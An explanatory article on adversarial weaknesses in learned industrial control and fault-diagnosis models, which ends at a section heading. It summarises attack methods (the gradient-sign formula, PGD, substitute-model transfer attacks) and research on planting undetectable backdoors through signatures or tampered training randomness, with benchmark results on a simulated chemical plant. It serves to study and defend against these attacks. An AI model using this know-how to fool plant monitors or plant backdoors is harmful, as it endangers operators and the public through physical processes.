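# Adversarial weaknesses in learned control and fault-diagnosis models, and whether explanations can find them

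## What are learned control and diagnostic models, and why are they opaque?

Industrial plants, power grids, buildings, drones and robots depend on automatic control. Instruments measure the state of a physical process, and a controller adjusts the equipment to keep that process where its operators want it. For most of the history of automation, engineers wrote the controller's rules themselves. Increasingly, they train a model instead, using data or trial and error. This learned controller turns sensor readings into control actions. A diagnostic model uses the same kind of readings to classify a machine or process as healthy or faulty, and often names the fault.

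Learned control and diagnostic models share a weakness with other machine-learning systems. A model can score well on its ordinary tests and still produce a badly wrong output when someone makes a small, deliberately chosen change to its input. The damage can be physical, because these models are part of operational technology (OT), the computers, networks and devices that monitor and run physical processes. Since people cannot readily follow how a model reaches its outputs, its owner may not know the weakness exists. Researchers have proposed explanation methods, which try to show why a model produced a given output, as one way to find it.

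### One reading's path through a plant

In a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates liquids by their boiling points, a sensor near the base might report a liquid level of 47% to the plant's control system when the target is 50%. A diagnostic model compares this reading with pressures, temperatures and flows elsewhere on the column and outputs either "normal" or a fault, such as a stuck valve or a drifting sensor. The controller uses the same reading to compute a new opening for the inlet valve, and an actuator (a motor or air-driven piston) moves the valve. More liquid flows in and the level rises, so the sensor's next reading depends partly on what the controller just did.

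Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop. It can correct many errors as it runs. If the valve opens slightly too far, the next reading shows the overshoot and the controller corrects it. This depends on accurate readings. If the sensor value is false and stays false, the controller keeps adjusting a level that was fine, and the real level drifts away from the target.

The simplest controller is a hand-written rule, such as "if the level falls below 45%, open the inlet valve fully". Large cooling plants use long programs of such rules. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual program, a "sequence of operations" that switches equipment on and off and chooses setpoints, the target values for lower-level controllers.

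A common lower-level controller is the PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative. Write e(t) for the error at time t, meaning the target minus the reading. The controller's output u(t), here the adjustment to the valve, is:

u(t) = Kp·e(t) + Ki·∫e(τ)dτ + Kd·de(t)/dt

The proportional term responds to the present error. At 47% the error is 3 points, so with Kp = 2 it opens the valve by 6 points. The integral term adds up past error and removes a shortfall that the proportional term alone would leave. If the error has been 3 points for ten minutes, the sum is 30, and with Ki = 0.1 the valve opens by 3 more points. The derivative term responds to the trend, which damps the approach to the target. If the error has just begun to shrink by 1 point a minute, then with Kd = 0.5 this term subtracts half a point, so the valve opens by 8.5 points in total.

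Three numbers and a target describe the whole controller. An engineer can work out in advance that a sensor error of 0.1 point shifts the proportional term by 0.2 point, at any level and at any time. The derivative term is more sensitive because it amplifies sudden jumps, so engineers often filter it or leave it out. A comparable calculation on paper is impractical for a typical neural network.

Companies want alternatives to PID because it handles one error at a time and reacts only after the error has appeared. In liquid-cooled data centres, according to the control company Phaidra (2026), a PID controller responds only once the coolant temperature changes, three to five minutes after the computers have started to heat up. Luo and colleagues point out that engineers also struggle to write rules by hand that come close to the best efficiency in all conditions, because a chiller plant has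 so many possible combinations of setpoints and the best one depends so much on weather and load.

### Three kinds of learned model

A fault classifier takes a window of recent readings, say two seconds of vibration from a motor, and computes a score for each class in its training data, such as healthy, worn bearing or misaligned shaft. The class with the highest score becomes the diagnosis. To train the model, engineers supply correctly labeled recordings, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until the scores agree with the labels. Reported accuracy can be very high. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) cites a classifier for rotating machinery, T4PdM, that reached 99.98% on one public collection of recordings and 98% on another. The paper also describes a related model, trained on three years of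 current, oil, pressure, speed and temperature data from industrial presses, that predicted breakdowns up to a month ahead. Accuracy on recordings of ordinary running and ordinary faults doesn't show how a classifier behaves when someone has chosen the input to fool it.

An anomaly detector needs no labelled faults, so it suits plants that rarely break down. It learns what normal operation looks like and predicts what each new set of readings should be. The difference between the actual and predicted values is called the residual, and the detector raises an alarm when the residual exceeds a threshold. A widely used design is the autoencoder, a neural network whose first half compresses the readings into a few numbers and whose second half rebuilds the readings from them. Because the network is trained only on normal data, it rebuilds normal readings well and abnormal ones badly. The detector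 cannot identify the fault. A low threshold also floods operators with false alarms, but raising it lets more real departures from normal operation go undetected.

The third kind, the reinforcement-learning policy, chooses actions. Its designers specify a state (what the policy observes), a set of actions (what it may change) and a reward (a numerical score). The policy is a mapping from states to actions, and training searches for one that maximises the expected sum of future rewards, usually giving later rewards somewhat less weight.

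Luo and colleagues, a team from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane, describe a real system in unusual detail. The state was 50 sensor values, recorded every five minutes. The action was a list of 12 values, some setpoints and others on/off commands. The reward was the negative of the plant's energy use over those five minutes, so lower energy use meant a higher reward. At each step the system sampled 100,000 permitted actions, and a group of neural networks predicted the energy use that would follow each one, along with 24 quantities that had to stay within limits. The system discarded actions predicted to break a limit and usually took the best of the rest, marking down those on which the networks disagreed. Occasionally it tried a less certain action to learn from the result. The team retrained the networks every day.

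The policy can guarantee limits on its actions, such as a minimum water setpoint, but limits on the results of those actions hold only "if the prediction model is correct", according to the paper. Part of the protection against a bad action therefore depends on the same learned model used to propose it. The building's management system also ran safety checks and could change an action before it reached the equipment.

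### Where learned controllers already run

Some learned models advise an operator, who decides whether to follow, while others control equipment directly. Google's data centres have used both kinds. From 2016, a model recommended cooling settings and staff carried them out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that by August 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly at several sites, within limits set by the operators, who could return to the old rules at any time. The operators had asked for the change because carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision.

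Sources disagree about whether Google's system counts as reinforcement learning. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) used the term, and Luo and colleagues call their own reinforcement-learning algorithm similar to Google's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) declines to count the case without a public primary source that rules out ordinary predictive control. The label matters little to the risk from misleading inputs, because neural networks' predictions determine which action is chosen in either case.

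The best-documented use of learned control in a chemical plant is in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, in a distillation column. The plant's existing automation, including PID control, could not handle two of the valves, so operators set them by hand. The control-systems company Yokogawa trained a reinforcement-learning policy on a simulator of the plant. At first, operators typed the policy's suggested valve positions into the control system themselves, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. The policy then controlled the two valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the policy after nearly a year of operation, and reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control. The policy remains in routine use, and staff can switch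 it off and return to normal control.

Later systems control more equipment. An AI system that ENEOS built with the Japanese company Preferred Networks has run a crude-oil distillation unit at ENEOS's Kawasaki refinery since January 2024. It tracks 24 key operating factors, on a unit with as many as 930 sensors, and adjusts 13 valves at once (ENEOS, 2024). In October 2025 Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated reinforcement-learning agents were directly controlling acid gas removal, which strips corrosive gases out of natural gas, at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. Detailed evaluation was still under way. Phaidra said in March 2026 that its reinforcement-learning agent for data centres, which sends setpoints to coolant distribution units, had cut temperature overshoots by 75% to 80% compared with well-tuned PID. It also said that the cloud company CoreWeave was extending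 the agent across its liquid-cooled fleet.

Other companies still keep a person between the model and the plant. Evonik and Imubit (2026) began an "open-loop" pilot at a Singapore chemical site in April 2026, in which a model informs operators but changes nothing itself. Evonik's C4 chemicals business also has advisory models in live use in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium, where operators review each recommendation before they adjust the plant, according to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*. The company is already developing a way to transfer the results to the control system automatically. In several of these cases, human review looks like a stage on the way to direct control, so relying on it as a lasting safeguard would be unwise.

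Most of these performance figures come from firms that sell or operate the systems. The test by Luo and colleagues is more informative than most because it alternated daily between the learned controller and Trane's rules. It found energy savings of about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. For data-centre cooling, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployment has lagged behind the algorithms, and Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable. Outsiders therefore know much more about how much steam or power a model saves than about how it behaves when its inputs are wrong.

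### Why people cannot follow them

A model is opaque if people can observe its outputs but cannot readily follow the reasons for them, even when they have its parameters. This opacity has three separate causes, which call for different remedies.

The most ordinary reason for opacity is secrecy. A vendor may treat the model as a trade secret and sell the plant a product it cannot inspect. Public announcements also omit details. ENEOS did not name the learning method behind the Kawasaki system, and Yokogawa did not list the valves or setpoints that the Fadhili agents may change. The plants' own engineers may well know more. A contract or a regulator can remove this obstacle by requiring disclosure.

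Even a fully disclosed model can be too large to understand. The networks that Luo and colleagues trained had 62 inputs and 25 outputs, which is small for a neural network, but every prediction still passed through layers of arithmetic that mix many of the inputs together. A person can check any single multiplication but cannot work out what all of them do together under every combination of weather, load and equipment. A smaller model would help if it did the job as well.

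The last obstacle is that nobody wrote a learned model's rules, so even a reader with unlimited time could not look up the reasons for them. When a hand-written rule looks odd, an engineer can find out who wrote it and why. With a learned model, people chose the reward and the training data, and an algorithm found parameters that scored well. At Yokkaichi, operators telephoned during the 35-day run to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways that had not occurred to them. The moves turned out well, and staff now study them for ideas. But good and bad unfamiliar moves look much the same in the control room, and there is no written intention to compare them with. This is also why an operator's approval of a model's advice can be a weak check. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint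 guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partner bodies, lists the lack of explainability among the risks of AI in OT because it makes errors hard to diagnose and systems hard to audit.

### The vocabulary of attack and explanation

An adversarial input is one that someone has chosen or altered to make a model give a wrong or harmful output. Ordinary sensor noise, however large, is not adversarial, because nobody chose it for its effect.

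To compare attacks fairly, researchers fix a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change they allow to any one input. They often measure it in standard deviations of each sensor's readings, so that one figure can cover temperatures, pressures and flows. If x is the true reading, x′ the altered one and σ the sensor's standard deviation, the attack must satisfy |x′ − x| ≤ ε·σ for every sensor. For a thermometer whose readings normally have a standard deviation of 0.8 °C, a budget of 0.1 allows a change of up to 0.08 °C, which an operator would be unlikely to notice on a screen. The smaller the budget at which a model fails, the more fragile it is. The budget is only a convention for experiments, and a real intruder could make larger changes.

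Attacks also differ in how much the attacker can see. An attacker with white-box access knows all of the model's parameters, while one with black-box access sees at most its inputs and outputs. In everyday speech, a "black box" is anything whose workings are obscure, but here the term describes only what the attacker can access. A plant's owner may have white-box access to a model that the plant's engineers do not understand. An attacker with the same access does not need to understand the model, because a computer can use the parameters to search for a small change to the input that has a large effect on the output.

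An explanation is an account of why a model produced the output it did. The most common form in this field is attribution, which assigns each input a share of one output. Shapley values, for example, do this by averaging an input's contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. Suppose a learned controller closes a valve by 4 points. An attribution might assign 3 of those points to the level sensor and 1 to the outdoor temperature. This helps an operator who wants to understand that particular move, but it doesn't show what the controller would have done if the level reading had been a tenth of a point higher.

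## Why can a model that passes its tests still be broken by a small change?

When a model has many inputs, changes that are each too small to notice can together cause a large change in its output. This happens even in a fault detector simple enough to work out by hand, so it doesn't depend on the complexity of a neural network.

### How small changes add up

Suppose a detector reads 52 sensors, the number of variables in the Tennessee Eastman benchmark, a simulated chemical plant used to compare diagnostic models. Each reading is standardised, so it gives the number of standard deviations above or below that sensor's average. The detector multiplies each reading by a weight of either 0.05 or −0.05, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total is too high.

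If every sensor shifts by 0.1 standard deviations, the worst case is that each shift has the same sign as its sensor's weight. Each shift then raises the score by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and all 52 together raise it by 0.26. If a coin toss decides the direction of each shift instead, most of the effects cancel. The score changes by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.005 × √52, or about 0.036. The worst-case change is about seven times that standard deviation, even though each sensor shifts by the same amount in both cases.

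If each of n inputs has a weight of size w and can change by up to ε, the worst shift in the output is εwn and the typical random shift is εw√n, so the ratio is √n. Many diagnostic models read a window of recent history as well as the latest values. A window of 32 readings from 52 sensors has 1,664 inputs, which raises the ratio to about 41.

The score also varies in normal running, and that variation grows with the number of inputs. If the sensors were independent, the score's standard deviation would be w√n, and the worst shift would be ε√n standard deviations, or 0.72 for 52 inputs and 4.1 for 1,664. Changing each reading by a tenth of its own standard deviation could therefore move the larger model's score well outside its normal range. Real sensors tend to move together, so the figures for a real plant would differ.

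Theorists have found the same gap between random noise and chosen changes for linear classifiers in general. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an example with 2,500 inputs in which random noise has to be at least 15 times larger than a chosen change to do the same harm. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) finds that an attacker who can choose the change only within a randomly selected 1% of the input's dimensions needs a change about ten times larger than an attacker with full freedom. In a model with thousands of inputs, that is still much smaller than the random noise needed for the same result.

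### The worst direction in a non-linear model

For any particular input to a neural network, a computer can calculate how fast the output would change if one sensor reading rose slightly. The list of these rates, one for each reading, is the gradient. For small changes, the gradient plays the same role as the weights in the linear detector, except that its values vary with the input instead of being fixed. The calculation takes little compute because training a network already relies on nearly the same one.

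Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step formula:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the true input, y the correct answer, θ the model's parameters and J the loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is ∇ₓJ, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each entry. If the gradient for three sensors is 0.4, −0.1 and 0.02, and the budget is 0.1, the formula shifts the sensors by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1. The loss rises by about 0.1 × (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.02) = 0.052. Even a sensor with little influence gets the full shift, since the budget limits each input separately. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

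Goodfellow and colleagues tried the formula on images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a maximum change per pixel (ε) of 0.25. A simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. After training on images with random noise of ±ε added to every pixel, the deeper network still got 86.2% of the adversarial images wrong. Random noise rarely lines up with the direction that most increases a model's error, so training on it teaches the model little about that direction.

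### Why trained models have such directions

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks have this weakness because they are nearly linear. Designers build them from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train, so the arithmetic of the 52-sensor detector applies to them too. Two results support this account: the one-step attack succeeds using a formula that assumes the loss changes linearly, and truly linear models also fail.

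*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel et al., 2018) corrected one part of the argument. The damage from a small change should grow with the square root of the number of inputs, not in direct proportion to it, because a network with more inputs normally starts with smaller weights. The paper proved this for most standard designs before training, and its experiments found the same growth after training unless a strong penalty kept the gradients small. Training a network after its training loss had stopped falling could also improve test accuracy while badly damaging robustness, so an engineer who picks the model with the best test score may be picking a more fragile one.

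There is also evidence against near-linearity. If the network were exactly linear around an image, the image and its adversarial version would lie on the same linear piece of the network's function. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found them on different pieces, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. The paper's conclusion that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption seems too strong, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the gradient alone closely predicted the damage, and a function can bend many times along a path while still climbing steadily. Near-linearity remains a good rough description of how small changes accumulate, but it doesn't explain what the model is responding to.

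Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the cause lies instead in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, which means it helps predict the class. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every input. Some features are useful but fragile. In a plant, one might be a faint ripple that accompanies a worn bearing in the training recordings. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a model will use the ripple as readily as a more robust feature, such as a loud knock.

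To test this idea, the team took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and altered each photograph slightly so that an existing classifier put it in a wrong class. They then relabelled it with that wrong class. To a person, the photographs just look mislabelled; a dog is labelled a cat, for example. The team trained a new model on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. If the alterations had been meaningless quirks of the first classifier, the new model should have done no better than chance, or 10%. It scored 63.3% when the wrong classes were random, against 95.3% for a model with normal training. When a fixed rule assigned the wrong classes, so that the visible content was consistently paired with a wrong label, the new model still scored 43.7%.

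That result is the best evidence for distinguishing between the two accounts, because near-linearity gives no reason to expect it. Two models trained on similar data are likely to learn similar fragile features, so an attack built on one will often work on the other. A second model trained on the same plant history is therefore a weaker cross-check than it looks.

Fragile features don't explain every adversarial example, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questioned whether they count as useful features at all. To sort attacks by type, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained four more networks for each one they attacked, with the same design but different random starting points. An attack that also shifts the outputs of those four is probably exploiting a feature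 of the data. If their outputs barely change, the attack is exploiting a flaw specific to one network, which the paper calls a bug. When attacks could change the input only slightly, a sizeable share of the successful ones exploited bugs. When larger changes were allowed, most used features.

Bugs were also fragile. In one test, Crawford and colleagues built attacks designed not to work on the other networks, then applied ordinary random crops, flips and rotations to the attacked images. About 86% of the images went back to the correct label. Standard attacks still worked about 95% of the time after the same changes.

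Fixing the problem by removing fragile features from the training data appears difficult. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set meant to contain only robust features and reported that ordinary training on it gave much more robust models. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the gain nearly vanished at a commonly used attack budget. Their model classified 2.0% of images correctly under attack, compared with 61.6% for one trained directly on adversarial inputs. They also found that the supposedly clean data still contained fragile features.

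Other recent work links adversarial weakness to superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has dimensions to hold separately. For instance, three features in a two-dimensional layer can point 120° apart, and raising one by 1 then lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5 each. With thousands of features, an attacker can combine many such side effects. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial weakness. In their toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed the robustness, and changing the robustness changed the amount of superposition. In a full-sized image network, they showed only that training for robustness reduced superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues more modestly that superposition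 is enough to make a model vulnerable, but that models can be vulnerable without it. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this work to Ilyas's account by proposing that adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, which leaves fewer features to pack in.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined the full set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. They estimated that natural photographs of a cat vary along only about 20 dimensions, while the inputs that a standard network confidently called "cat" varied along about 3,060. That set fills so much of the space that nearly every image is close to one the network would call a cat. Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets tended to be more robust, although this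 correlation does not show which causes which.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that attacks on the same photographs became steadily easier as the number of pixels increased. Several proofs that adversarial inputs are inevitable in high dimensions assume that each class of images spreads smoothly through the space, but the researchers found that real classes are far more tightly confined. Those proofs therefore do not explain why more pixels make attacks easier, and the paper leaves the cause open.

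Almost all of these experiments used images. A window of 1,664 sensor values is comparable in size to a CIFAR-10 picture, so there is no obvious reason why diagnostic models would be immune. Only tests on plant data can show how vulnerable they are. The causes probably overlap, and nobody has shown that one of them explains the others.

### What a clean test record proves

Engineers usually test a model on data it has not seen, drawn from the same kind of operation as its training data. This estimates how often the model will fail in ordinary use. Even if the model passes n independent trials without a failure, engineers can conclude only that its true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence (the "rule of three").

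A model with failure rate p passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the rule p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 3,000 clean trials, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. This holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real operation, which is hard to achieve with plant data. Readings taken five minutes apart are often nearly identical, so a month of them may contain far fewer independent trials than readings.

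Even a correct bound of this kind covers only inputs that arise by chance. Suppose the 52-sensor detector's score is 0.13 below the alarm threshold, and an engineer tests it by shifting every sensor up or down by 0.1 at random. The score reaches the threshold only if at least 39 of the 52 shifts go the harmful way, which happens about once in 5,000 tries. A run of 3,000 trials has a better than even chance of containing no failures, and the engineer could then correctly report a failure rate below 0.1%. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights would still succeed every time with changes of the same size.

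More random testing doesn't solve the problem. With 1,664 inputs, random shifts would essentially never produce even half of the worst-case effect, however many the engineer tried. The average failure rate measures how much of the ordinary input space is dangerous, but an attacker needs only one dangerous point close to the current reading. There can be one near every reading even when such points make up a negligible share of the input space.

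### Searching for failures on purpose

Random testing can also miss failures that involve no attacker. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind study, compared random testing with directed search on two kinds of simulated agent. One drove a car and failed if it hit a wall. The other kept a human-like body with 21 joint movements standing and failed if it fell. The tester could choose only the shape of the track or the initial pose, within the range the environment normally produced, and did not alter what the agents sensed.

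The finished agents failed too rarely to show where they were weak, but earlier versions had failed often during training. The team used records of those earlier versions to train a second network to predict the chance of failure from each starting condition. They then drew a batch of random starting conditions, ran the finished agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

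The median results over five agents of each kind were:

| Simulated task | Random testing: runs to find a failure | Directed search: runs to find a failure | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Standing body | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The standing agent had trained for about 300,000 runs. Random testing would have needed more runs than that for a 95% chance of finding a fall, so a test as long as training could have found none. Random testing needed an expected 77 hours of computing time to find one fall, while directed search needed six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

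Random testing was also a poor way to choose between models. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the standing agent, and 36 never failed under random testing, so the results gave no basis for choosing among those 36. Using directed search, they identified the weaker versions and selected one that was more than three times as reliable.

The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier versions. If training removes the old failures but introduces new kinds, the predictor may direct the search to the wrong situations. In one case, a simpler search that replayed every situation in which the agent had failed during training found no failures, because the agent had learned to handle all of them, but it still failed in other situations. A directed search that finds no failures is therefore stronger evidence of safety than a random test that finds none, but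 it does not prove that the agent is safe.

### Accidental flaws and planted ones

The weaknesses described so far are accidents of training, but someone can also plant one deliberately. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, and one way to install it is to add altered examples to the training data. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, gives the example of a traffic-sign classifier that reads a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed limit of 100. The classifier reads ordinary signs correctly, so testing it on the usual data doesn't reveal the backdoor.

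Anyone with enough access and skill can look for an accidental flaw, but a well-made backdoor may be usable only by whoever holds its secret. A dishonest supplier could also add a backdoor after a model has been made robust against accidental flaws.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a buyer could always find such a backdoor by inspecting the model carefully enough. It proves two theorems, each relying on an unproven assumption that cryptographers widely accept. In both, "undetectable" means that no algorithm can find the backdoor in a feasible amount of time, though traces of it may exist.

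One theorem shows that a dishonest supplier can hide a backdoor in any classifier, however it was trained, from a buyer who can only query the model. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The altered model checks whether part of its input is a valid signature for the rest. If so, it gives the output the supplier chose, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Without the key, a tester cannot feasibly find even one input on which the two models differ. Seeing some triggered inputs does not help an outsider make new ones. The construction is not designed to hide the signature checker from someone who can read the model's parameters.

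The other theorem covers a buyer with full white-box access, including the training data. It applies only to random Fourier features, a narrow class of model in which the first layer's weights are random and training adjusts only the last layer. It also assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve even approximately. The supplier runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A small change can then flip the resulting model's classification of any input, yet no feasible inspection can distinguish the model from one that wasn't tampered with. The backdoor's practical weakness is that its trigger is the same addition to every input, so anyone who sees one input with and without the trigger can reuse it.

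Goldwasser and colleagues summarise their findings as "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard cryptographic assumptions, which goes further than their theorems. They proved the white-box result for random Fourier features and a similar one for a simple network with one random layer, and they describe it as a proof of concept. Most neural networks adjust all their layers during training, and the paper leaves open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor could survive that process. Where the theorem applies, no explanation method that a computer can feasibly run can detect the backdoor. Experiments are needed to show whether such methods find cruder backdoors.

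*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) narrows the threat from one common kind of backdoor, which enters a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If training can teach the model the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs, a defender can learn that rule by running the same training, with no more labelled examples than the attacker used. This holds even if the attacker hides a secret key in the rule. Kaneko's experiments on four language models agreed with the proof, and none of the backdoors tested was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

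This doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, because they consider a supplier who tampers with the random numbers or adds the signature checker directly. It also doesn't guarantee that a defender will notice a backdoor, because reconstruction requires examples of the trigger, and a plant where the backdoor has never fired has none. The two results do suggest that it matters who trained the model. A company that trains its own model on data of doubtful origin could in principle reconstruct a backdoor once it has examples. If an untrusted supplier trained the model, inspecting the finished model may not be enough, and the buyer would need some assurance about the training itself, including where the random numbers came from.

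## How badly do fault-diagnosis models fail?

Most of the experiments that explain adversarial weakness used photographs. The fullest test on plant data is *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark on the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant. Its three neural networks each diagnosed about 90% of cases correctly before they were attacked. White-box attacks cut this to between 50% and 61% by moving each reading by at most 0.015 standard deviations, which is 0.012 °C for a thermometer with a standard deviation of 0.8 °C.

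### Six attacks on a simulated plant

The team used 100 simulated runs for each of 28 fault types. In each run, the plant moves gradually from normal operation into a fault while 52 sensors record 2,000 readings each. A network takes 32 consecutive time steps, or 1,664 numbers, as input and outputs "normal" or one of the 28 faults.

The simplest network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), treats the window as one long list of numbers. A gated recurrent unit network (GRU) processes it one time step at a time and keeps a running memory. A temporal convolutional network (TCN) slides small filters along the time axis. Their accuracies on unaltered data were 0.89, 0.91 and 0.90, respectively.

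The mildest attack is random noise, which moves each reading up or down by the full budget ε with equal probability. The one-step attack uses the gradient-sign formula, and projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats it in smaller steps. DeepFool pushes the input towards the nearest wrong diagnosis, and the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) searches for the smallest change that causes an error. These last four attacks need white-box access. The sixth attack runs the one-step formula on a substitute model instead of the target. The team tested 20 budgets up to 0.3, applying the same cap to every attack.

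| Attack | MLP, ε = 0.015 | GRU, ε = 0.015 | TCN, ε = 0.015 | MLP, ε = 0.30 | GRU, ε = 0.30 | TCN, ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| One-step | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| One-step on a substitute | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| DeepFool | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
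| C&W | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

The published figures for DeepFool and C&W on the MLP are identical at every budget, so one set may be a copying error.

At the smallest budget, random noise did almost nothing, while a chosen change of the same size ruined about a third of the diagnoses. At ε = 0.06, noise cut the GRU's score to 0.54 and the TCN's to 0.55, about as low as the one-step attack did at ε = 0.015. Noise therefore had to be about four times as large as a chosen change to do the same damage to these two networks, and about six times as large for the MLP. The linear detector with 1,664 inputs would suggest a factor of 41. The factor was smaller for the networks because they were also fragile to random errors, and their clean test scores had revealed neither weakness.

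PGD is normally stronger than the one-step attack, but it stopped lowering the MLP's accuracy at ε = 0.09, where accuracy stayed at 0.46, while DeepFool lowered it to 0.24. Most likely, the gradient of the loss was almost zero on the windows the MLP still classified correctly, so PGD had no direction to follow. High accuracy against one attack may show only that the attack failed to make further progress, so the lowest score in each column is a better guide to the model's weakness.

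Pozdnyakov and colleagues reported overall accuracy, which counts a missed fault and a false alarm as the same kind of error, although the two are very different for an operator. A companion paper on the team's testing software, by Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues in *AADMIP*, gives an example of a false alarm in which a network diagnosed a slightly altered window of normal operation as fault 16.

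### Why an attack on a copy works

Pozdnyakov and colleagues built the substitute by recording the target's inputs and outputs and training their own MLP to reproduce them. At ε = 0.015, the attack computed on the substitute was somewhat weaker than the one computed on the target itself. At ε = 0.03, the resulting accuracies differed by at most three percentage points for any network. The researchers judged the substitute attack the easiest to carry out and potentially the most dangerous.

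An attack designed on a copy of the target model works partly because the copy is trained on the target's outputs, so it probably learns the same fragile features. The copy also doesn't have to be very accurate. The one-step formula uses only the sign of each gradient entry, and in the linear detector, a copy that gets a share p of the signs right achieves 2p − 1 of the worst-case effect. With 60% of the signs right, the attack achieves 20% of the worst-case effect, which with 1,664 inputs is still about eight times the typical effect of random noise.

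If shared features are the reason, an attack should transfer best between models of similar design. An experiment on bearing faults supports this. In *RES-HD*, Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli (2022) computed attacks on one convolutional network and tried them on eight other neural networks. They measured the damage as clean accuracy divided by accuracy under attack, so a ratio of 2 means the model lost half its accuracy. On one set of recordings, the ratio was 1.4 to 1.5 for two purely recurrent networks and 2.3 to 2.8 for three hybrids that combined the first network's whole design with a recurrent part. When the team reduced the shared part to a single convolutional layer, the ratio fell to between 1.5 and 1.6.

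The paper attributes the difference to convolutional layers in general. But the stripped-down hybrids kept one such layer and did about as well as the recurrent networks, so the deeper shared structure seems to matter more.

The most resistant model in that experiment used hyperdimensional computing, which turns each window into a list of about 10,000 numbers, adds up the lists for each fault, and diagnoses a new window by finding the most similar total. Its ratio was 1.24 on the same recordings, and it trained up to 25 times faster than the neural networks. But Gungor and colleagues attacked it only with inputs computed on a very different model. Its good score may reflect that difference, and an attack designed for hyperdimensional computing could work much better.

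### What the defences cost

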